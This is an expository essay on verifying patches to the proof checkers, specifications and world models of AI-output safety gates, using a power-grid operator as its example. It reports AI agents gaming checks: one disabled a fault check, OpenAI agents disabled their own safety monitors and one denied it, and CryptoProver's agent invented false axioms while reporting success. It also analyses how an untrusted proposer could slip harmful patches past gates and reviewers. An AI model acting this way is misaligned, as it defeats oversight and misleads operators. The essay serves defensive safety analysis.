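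Level 11 checks this proof about 190 times as fast as Level 2. Some levels helped only with what came later. Level 5, for example, was slower on this proof than Level 4.

Checking the whole sequence of 13,563 theorems takes five days on the slow but verified software that Davis and Myreen built for the purpose. The grid operator could accept that delay, because her new checker would save five hours and fifty minutes per controller and make up the five days after 21 controllers.

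How Milawa links the proof to the running code matters for any gate that accepts patches. The fidelity claim is about a function defined in Milawa's logic, but the kernel then runs a Lisp program. If the two could differ, a dishonest proposer could prove fidelity for a harmless function and have the kernel run another. To prevent this, Milawa creates both from the same definition and doesn't let users redefine the kernel's own functions.

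### What an outside observer has to believe

Kookamara's *Milawa*, a short description of the project, explains why someone who trusts the first checker can trust the last. The first checker, A, is short enough for people to verify by reading. A verifies B, B verifies C, and each later checker accepts only formulas that A could also accept.

The argument is by induction. Suppose the current checker has accepted only theorems of T. It accepts a proof of the next checker's fidelity claim, so that claim is a theorem of T. If the observer is right to believe it, the next checker will also accept only theorems of T. The same reasoning applies to every later patch, so the millionth checker relies on the same theory as the first. Unlike each generation in a chain of agents with descending theories, a patch does not use up a level of a stronger theory.

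To rely on T's proof of the fidelity claim, the observer has to believe that when T proves that a proof exists, one does. Believing that T is consistent isn't quite enough. For example, adding the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" to ordinary arithmetic gives a theory that is consistent if arithmetic is, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. But this theory proves that every statement has a proof in it, so it proves the fidelity claim even for a checker that accepts everything.

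She can assume less if the patch includes a converter, a program that turns any certificate New accepts into a full proof for Old. T must then prove that the converter always works. If the converter has a known limit on its running time, the consistency of T is enough. A failure on any certificate would be a calculation that T could reproduce, so T would be inconsistent. Davis's functions for expanding shortcuts are converters. A converter also lets the operator audit New by expanding a few accepted certificates and running Old on the results overnight.

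The induction depends on the first checker being sound. If Old has a bug, an untrusted proposer can exploit it to forge a fidelity proof and install a checker that accepts anything. Repairing Old afterwards won't help, because Old is no longer in use. An operator who finds a bug in a checker therefore has to recheck every patch it approved. It also makes sense to require several independent checkers for patches, even if one is enough for controllers.

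### Why the system cannot prove this about itself

T can prove the fidelity claim for one good checker after another. It cannot prove in general that the rule for accepting patches is safe, which would mean proving, for every checker C:

if T proves that C is faithful, then C is faithful.

Let C be the checker that accepts everything. C is faithful only if T proves every statement, that is, only if T is inconsistent. Suppose T proved the implication "if T proves that C is faithful, then C is faithful." By Löb's theorem, T would also prove that C is faithful, and therefore that T is inconsistent, which would make T untrustworthy.

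An agent that reasons in T can therefore examine each new checker as it arrives, but it cannot prove in advance that its rule will admit only faithful checkers. This restriction is mild for a gate, because the operator can reason in a stronger theory than T.

Davis and Myreen used HOL4, whose logic is stronger than Milawa's, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that its kernel follows the logic, and that the software beneath executes the kernel correctly. The kernel proof covers the "switch" command, which installs a new checker. Any checker that meets the kernel's conditions accepts only what the logic's rules can derive, so the result covers future checkers as well as the ten that Davis installed. Together, these proofs show that Milawa, on any input, either stops with an error message or reports only true statements.

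A program that always stopped with an error would satisfy this theorem too. Davis and Myreen ruled this out by running Milawa through all its levels.

The work on Milawa and its software took about four person-years. The proof uncovered no bug that could let the kernel accept a false statement, but it revealed two minor bugs in the kernel, which many careful people had read. Both bugs also appear in the main text of the thesis.

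### A checker for a stronger theory

The AI system might also propose a checker with an extra axiom. It could have a legitimate reason, since a stronger theory can have shorter proofs. Davis and Myreen expect proofs in higher-order logic to be much shorter than Milawa's basic proofs. But if the new checker accepts statements that T doesn't prove, the fidelity claim is false.

Some additions to the checker, such as definitions, require no new trust. A definition gives a new name to something T can already describe, so anything the new checker proves in the old vocabulary also has a proof in T. The operator can ask for a fidelity claim limited to statements about safety, and a certificate in T can establish that claim.

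An axiom that really strengthens the theory is different, as work on a theorem prover called HOL Light illustrates. All of HOL Light's theorems pass through a kernel of about 400 lines, and Harrison (2006), in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, wanted to verify that kernel using HOL Light itself. By Gödel's theorem, its logic, HOL, cannot prove its own consistency. Harrison instead proved two results close to it:

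- HOL with one extra axiom proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

He proved both results by building a model, which assigns a set to every type of object in the logic, and showing that the rules of inference never lead from truths to a falsehood. HOL has an infinite type of individuals, a type of sets of individuals, a type of sets of those sets, and so on, each larger than the one before. The model needs a single set larger than all of these, and HOL cannot prove that such a set exists.

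The extra axiom guarantees a set large enough for the model. Under this axiom, there is a set larger than the set of counting numbers, and if any other set is smaller than it, the collection of that other set's subsets is also smaller than it. Without the axiom of infinity, every type can be finite, and any infinite set is large enough for the model.

Harrison considers the second result reassuring, even though it covers a weaker logic, because almost all the implementation bugs in HOL systems had involved renaming variables, and such a bug leads to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. He also answers the objection that a bug in HOL Light could have let through a false proof of its own correctness. He argues that it would be odd for a bug nobody had met elsewhere to appear in just this proof, and that Isabelle/HOL, a prover with different internals, can check HOL Light's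 proofs.

His model of the kernel left out the rules for making definitions. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, later added these rules and produced a verified version of the kernel. Its theorems state an explicit assumption about the universe of sets instead of relying on an axiom added to the prover, so a reader can see exactly where the extra strength is assumed.

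### Who approves a new axiom

No certificate in T can justify an axiom like Harrison's. Let T′ be T with an added axiom that lets it prove that T is consistent. If T′ is consistent, T cannot prove even the conditional statement "if T is consistent, then so is T′". If T proved this, T′ would prove it too, because T′ contains T. Since T′ also proves that T is consistent, it would then prove its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent.

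Only reasons from outside T can justify accepting such an axiom. Harrison's reason is that his axiom follows from the usual axioms of set theory, which mathematicians have studied for about a century. An AI system can present arguments of this kind, but the operator, advised by logicians, must decide whether to believe them. She should be especially wary of unfamiliar axioms, because an axiom that looks harmless may imply, after a very long derivation, that a dangerous controller is safe.

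T can sometimes prove the conditional statement when the new axiom adds less strength. That is enough for any claim that, if false, could be refuted by a finite calculation. If T′ proved a false claim of this type, it would also prove the result of the refuting calculation and so contradict itself. The grid inequality is such a claim if the world model is finite and its probabilities are fractions. The Riemann hypothesis can also be stated in this form. A consistency proof like the one Claude wrote for con-leche therefore supports a checker's verdict on either claim.

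A consistent proof system can still prove a false claim that something will eventually happen. For example, adding the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" to arithmetic gives a consistent system, which proves that a search for a contradiction in arithmetic will succeed. No finite calculation refutes this claim.

The operator will rarely need to make these decisions. The certificates for her controllers consist of multiplications and inequalities, which a weak theory can handle, so she could refuse all new axioms with little loss.

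### Changes beneath the checker

A fidelity claim treats the checker as a mathematical function, but machine code on a chip decides whether a controller runs. The claim doesn't cover the compiler that produced this code, so the compiler is part of the trusted base. A compiler that mistranslates a single comparison can turn a rejection into an acceptance. Someone could also alter a compiler to do this only when it compiles the proof checker, and the checker's source code would look normal.

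For a new compiler, the operator needs a proof that whenever the compiled checker accepts, the mathematical function accepts too. The proof doesn't have to cover crashes, because a checker that crashes approves nothing.

Davis and Myreen built the Lisp system Jitawa to run the theorem prover Milawa. Jitawa compiles each new checker as Milawa installs it, so Jitawa's correctness theorem covers the translation of future checkers. Most theorem provers depend on language software that is much larger than their own critical code, often with 15 to 50 megabytes of source. Jitawa consists of 8,200 lines of verified machine code and an unverified 200-line C program. It stops with an error when it runs out of memory or a number is too large for it to handle. It takes about eight times as long as a leading ordinary Lisp system.

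The theorem makes the trusted base smaller and changes what it contains. The observer no longer has to trust a large Lisp system, but now relies on HOL4, the operating system, and a mathematical model of the processor that covers about 50 instructions. Davis and Myreen derived this 64-bit model from an older 32-bit one that had been tested extensively against real chips, but they tested the 64-bit version less thoroughly.

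No proof can completely settle whether a new chip will run the checker correctly. Davis and Myreen separate the exact question of what a program would do on a machine that follows its instructions from the inexact question of whether a physical machine follows them. A certificate can show that the new chip's design carries out the same instructions as the old one, and the proofs about the checker then carry over to that design. Inspection and measurement are still needed to check whether the factory made the chip as designed. The operator can limit her risk by keeping an old machine to recheck every patch. Patches are rare enough that the delay doesn't matter.

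### Gates that rely on tests

Developers usually test a new checker instead of proving anything about it. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) gives the standard rule that after n independent trials without an error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. If New correctly rejects 10,000 invalid certificates, its rate of false acceptance is probably below three in 10,000 for certificates chosen in the same random way. This gives little protection against an untrusted proposer, who could write New to accept one peculiar invalid certificate that no random test would include. A fidelity proof rules out New accepting any invalid certificate, including that one.

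The Darwin Gödel Machine is the best-known system that modifies itself based on tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the Gödel machine's requirement for proof with trials on programming tasks, because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, a new testing tool that seems sure to help a programming agent might confuse it instead.

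The system starts with one agent, made of ordinary code around a language model whose weights never change. In each round, the software picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studies records of its own performance, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The modified agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score has fallen, because a poor version may lead to a better one.

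Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. A version in which the original agent made all the changes did worse, so the agents had become better at improving agents. Requiring proof would probably have prevented these large gains. A bad change wasted only some computing time because the experiments ran in a sandbox under human supervision, but a bad change to the checker in a gate could do far more harm.

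The agents could not edit the process that selected and archived them, but Zhang and colleagues report that one got a perfect result on a check for a particular fault by disabling the check instead of fixing the fault. Even when agents cannot edit the tests, scores can rise while a system gets worse, as in Moser and colleagues' example.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), some newer systems, such as Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. In *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026), Perrier argues that some part of a system has to stay unmodified for its changes to count as changes to the same system. In his algebraic model, if an update alters the part that tells the system's states apart, the update generally won't preserve a self-description built from that part. He notes that the Gödel machine keeps its background for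 proofs fixed, while systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine keep their benchmarks fixed. Milawa replaces its checker ten times, but the definition of a Level 1 proof stays fixed, and every fidelity claim refers to that definition.

These conditions don't matter if an agent can change the checker without submitting a patch. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one then denied it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that one agent had switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system, and the other had removed its monitor while copying code from another project. Neither change had to pass a check first. The grid operator therefore has to store her checker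 where no agent can write to it, and let only the gate replace it.

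## What can be proved when the output changes the specification or the world model

The grid operator can judge a new proof checker against the old one, because both should accept only theorems of T, but she has no such standard for a new demand model or a new definition of a blackout. Every certificate assumes the current specification and world model, so none can establish that their replacements are right. The right demand model depends on how people will use electricity, and the right definition of a blackout depends on how much risk they should have to bear.

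A proof can still establish how the new standard relates to the old one. For some patches, this is enough to show that the operator loses no protection.

### Wider models and stronger specifications

Suppose a patch replaces the set of dynamics M with M′, the definition of harm with harm′, and the limit ε with ε′. The operator keeps all her earlier protection if three conditions hold:

- M′ contains every member of M.
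- Every outcome that counts as harm also counts as harm′.
- ε′ is no higher than ε.

If an output a passes the new gate, then for every m in M,

P_m(harm | a) ≤ P_m(harm′ | a) ≤ ε′ ≤ ε.

The first inequality holds because harm′ covers at least the same outcomes as harm, and the second because m is also in M′. A certificate for the new standard therefore also proves the old claim. T can prove the three conditions without proving that either standard is right, so Löb's theorem does not prevent this. The original guarantee still holds after any number of such patches, because each one preserves what the previous standard guaranteed.

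The new model can use different variables from the old one. It might describe whole districts where the old model described single substations. Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "sound abstraction" for a simpler model that allows a counterpart of every behavior the detailed model allows. If the proposer proves that the new model is a sound abstraction of the old one, and that every harmful outcome still counts as harmful, the same argument applies.

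A gate can automatically accept patches that only add dynamics to the world model, even from a dishonest proposer. If the added dynamics are nonsense, the gate may reject some good controllers, but it won't accept any that it would have rejected before. A patch that removes dynamics needs evidence that they cannot occur, and a patch that loosens the specification needs approval from someone with the authority to give it.

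### The demand model in numbers

Suppose the old demand model has 40 patterns, and the AI system's patch adds six with an evening surge from electric cars and drops nine as obsolete. The table gives three controllers' chances of causing a blackout within a year, in the worst pattern of each group. The operator's limit is 1 in 10,000.

| Controller | Patterns that stay (chance in 10,000) | Patterns the patch drops | Patterns the patch adds | Old model (40) | Additions only (46) | Whole patch (37) |
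|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 40 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| C | 0.4 | 25 | 0.8 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The new patterns are worth adding because Controller B passes today and would be dangerous once enough people charge their cars in the evening. But the patch also calls for caution, because the patched gate would accept Controller C, which the old gate rejects. The operator should therefore split the patch in two, accept the additions at once, and ask for evidence about the removals.

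That evidence has to be very strong. Once the gate ignores the nine patterns, an untrusted proposer can design a controller that fails whenever one of them occurs. If the chance that one occurs in a given year is q, the total risk can be as high as the gate's limit plus q. Even if the operator halves the gate's limit to leave room for this, q must be at most 1 in 20,000. The operator would need about 60,000 years of records without any of the nine patterns to be 95% confident that q is that low, by the rule Tan gives for trials without an error.

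She needs a physical reason instead. If all nine patterns involve a steelworks running at full load during a cold spell, and the owners have demolished the steelworks, she can drop them. A forecast that cold spells will become rarer is not enough.

The operator could also keep the old standard and look for a design that meets it. Dalrymple planned for software that compares incoming data with the world model during operation. If demand departs from the 37 remaining patterns, such a monitor could switch the grid to a backup controller certified for all 46. A proof for the whole system would have to cover the time before the monitor reacts, but the operator would not have to predict whether the old patterns will return.

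Evidence about demand cannot settle whether to loosen the specification. Suppose the AI system proposes a limit of 1 in 5,000 because the current one forces the grid to burn more gas. Even if it is right about the gas, the people who would lose power in a blackout bear the extra risk, and the operator has no special authority to accept it for them. The decision therefore belongs to those people or to a body that represents them, such as a regulator.

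### Changes that only look safe

The three conditions are enough for the operator's inequality, but they can fail to protect her under other kinds of specification, such as Dalrymple's, which doesn't count people who would have been harmed even if the controller had done nothing. Suppose "harmed" means losing power for more than four hours, and a patch lowers this to one hour. The new definition covers more outcomes, but it can make the specification more lenient. For example, a customer might lose power for six hours because of what the controller does, when they would have lost it for only two if the controller had done nothing. This counts against the controller under the old definition but not under the new one, because a two-hour outage now counts as harm and so the customer would have been harmed anyway.

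A do-nothing baseline can also make it unsafe to widen the model. Adding members to M does no damage if the gate applies Dalrymple's formula to each member separately. But suppose the specification compares worst cases, so that a controller passes if its highest blackout probability across M is no higher than that of doing nothing. If the highest probability is 3% for the controller and 1% for doing nothing, the controller fails. A patch then adds a pattern in which the probability is 3% for the controller and 5% for doing nothing. The worst cases are now 3% and 5%, so the same controller passes.

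World models that consist of a single probability distribution have a similar weakness, because adding a possibility takes probability away from the others. Suppose storms have a probability of 1% in such a model, and a controller causes a blackout in 1.5% of storms and never otherwise. Its total risk is 1.5 in 10,000, which is too high. If a patch then adds mild weather with half of the total probability, the probability of a storm falls to 0.5% and the controller's risk falls to 0.75 in 10,000. The controller now passes, although the new model still allows everything the old one did. To avoid this, the world model must be a set of distributions, and a patch must add a new distribution without changing the old ones. Dalrymple also wants sets because some ranges of possibilities don't come with probabilities.

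A patch can also change what the specification means without changing its formula. In Dalrymple's design, the definition of "harmed" can be written in the same language as the world model, so it may be in the same files as the demand patterns. If a patch to those files raises the threshold for a blackout from 50,000 customers without power to 500,000, the old and new formulas will still match. To detect the change, the gate has to replace every defined term with its full definition before it compares them. Even then, the comparison won't reveal a change to the meters that causes an undercount of customers without power.

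Finally, a patch that meets all three conditions can leave no permitted action. If it adds a demand pattern that exceeds what the region's power stations can supply, no controller can pass, and the grid will have no approved controller once the current approval expires. A dishonest AI system could reach this point through many small patches that each pass automatically, whereas reversing any of them would require evidence or a human decision.

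The operator can prevent this by automatically accepting a patch only if it comes with a certificate showing that at least one available controller meets the new standard. Controller A in the table meets it. She also has to recheck the controllers already in use, since their certificates don't cover the added patterns. If controller B is running the grid, she has to replace it.

### CryptoProver

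*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that stops an AI agent from weakening the claim it has to prove. The agent verifies existing cryptographic software without changing the code. People supply a trusted library of facts and axioms, and contracts that state what each public function must do. The agent writes the proofs, along with specifications for the internal steps that connect the code to the contracts. It can revise these specifications because a trivial one would not help it prove the contracts, which stay fixed.

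An early version of CryptoProver relied mostly on instructions in the agent's prompt. On Curve25519-dalek, a library that the messaging app Signal uses, the agent reported success on 97.1% of the required proofs. The researchers audited the result and found that 11 proofs rested on axioms the agent had invented, ten of which were false. One of these implied that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. Another five proofs worked in their own module but broke proofs in others.

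In that version, software enforced only the rule against changing the specification under proof, and that rule held through all 451 rounds of work. The prompt also prohibited adding axioms or breaking other modules, but the agent did both. Sun and colleagues trace the invented axioms to long sessions in which the agent kept rereading its own earlier work. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 claims for $45.

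CryptoProver now has eight automatic gates. One compares the specification under proof, byte for byte, with a copy that the agent cannot alter. Another rejects any work that introduces an axiom with a new name. An agent could get around this by changing an existing axiom and keeping its name, much as a patch could redefine "harmed". Another gate therefore rejects any edit to the files that hold the axioms and shared definitions. Other gates reject changes to the checking software, as well as any use of commands that make the verifier accept a claim without proof.

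With these gates in place, the agent finished Curve25519-dalek in 11.4 hours at a cost of $466.99. The proofs passed all 2,031 of the verifier's checks and used 48 axioms, all from the trusted library. Sun and colleagues also gave the task to the same model without CryptoProver's software. After 7.42 hours, at a cost of $1,117.17, the model reported the task complete, but its work still had five compiler errors and two verification errors.

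A byte-for-byte comparison needs no proof, but it is cruder than the three conditions because it rejects improvements as well as weakenings. That suits a library whose contracts should stay the same. The grid operator can't freeze her demand model, because demand keeps changing, but she can still have software enforce the rule, using records the AI system cannot edit.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their gates block only the forms of cheating they were built to detect. The result also does not show that the contracts, which people wrote, specify the right requirements.

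### Who reviews the other patches

Under the original plan for ARIA's programme, people would review every patch the AI systems proposed, and a version control system would record each one. Dalrymple wanted teams of people to audit the models because every certificate would depend on them. Diverse groups of stakeholders would decide what risk was acceptable and whether each new system could be deployed.

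Some of the patches Dalrymple had in mind could easily narrow a model by accident. For example, he wanted AI systems to clean up data by proposing changes that make it "consistent and plausible". An extreme peak in demand can look like a faulty meter reading, and deleting it would remove the kind of case a safety model needs.

The 2026 thesis for the same programme puts more weight on the speed of review. Ammann writes that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. Because she expects trust to concentrate in specifications and world models, she wants tools that point reviewers to hidden assumptions and unusual cases, so that a small team can oversee a much larger group of AI agents. She also proposes a database that can reject any change that comes without a proof, which would be a natural place to enforce the three conditions.

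This could save a lot of review time. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 patches a day and a careful review takes an hour. Reviewing them all would take 125 people working eight-hour days. If 950 of the patches only widen the model or strengthen the specification, and the gate accepts those automatically, seven people can review the rest. The operator would also have to limit how many patches of the other kinds an AI system may submit, or it could submit more than the reviewers can handle.

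### How well reviewers catch mistakes

Recent studies suggest that AI systems often write incorrect program specifications, even when the rest of their work is good. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.1% of a set of real software issues, but that 63.6% of the specifications it wrote failed a later audit.

Automatic checks miss some of these mistakes. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had AI models write Lean specifications for 3,037 programming problems. Each specification came in two versions, one that states what a correct answer is and one that a computer can run on test cases. All had passed the tests and a review by AI judges. Attempts to prove that the two versions agreed exposed errors in 31 problems. Experts then checked 300 of the problems by hand and found errors in 21, and an attempt to prove a program correct exposed one more. In nine cases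 both versions contained the same misunderstanding, so a proof that they agreed could not reveal it.

AI models can do some of this reviewing. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, tested them on 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal statement, some of which did not match. Each reviewer's score was the average of the share of matching statements it accepted and the share of mismatched ones it rejected. A model that read both texts scored between 80% and 84%, depending on the formal language. Scores rose to between 88% and 93% when one model translated the formal statement into English without seeing the requirement and another compared the two English texts. Hiding the requirement helps because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to assume that the formal statement describes sorting.

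The two-step method caught 88.4% of the bad Lean statements, while a single model with the same background information caught 95.9%. The two-step method still had a higher average score because it wrongly rejected fewer good statements. A gate should usually use the stricter reviewer, even if its average is lower, because a wrong specification can let through any number of unsafe outputs.

The evidence closest to the operator's problem comes from *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), in which an expert checked 30 edits made to bring a specification into line with a program. Five of the edits introduced incorrect claims.

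People also have trouble with formal specifications. *STL* (2023) reports an experiment in which people used specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time, to judge whether a system would behave as intended. They could not do so reliably, and the experts among them were overconfident. AI assistance may not fix this. Tan cites research in which an AI system's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, correct or not. Another study Tan cites found that the errors of more than 350 language models were substantially correlated, so using several AI reviewers helps less than one might hope.

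Most of these specifications were short, and reviewers could compare them with a written requirement. They would have no such requirement for checking a forecast of next winter's demand. The mistakes were also accidental or planted by simple rules, whereas an untrusted AI system could choose the ones that reviewers are most likely to miss. Even if reviewers have an independent 90% chance of catching each harmful patch, an AI system that submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one through.

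The operator can reduce this risk by requiring every new controller, for a trial period, to pass under both the old model and the new, narrower one. She can't use controllers like C during that period, but it gives her time to find out whether the old patterns have gone.
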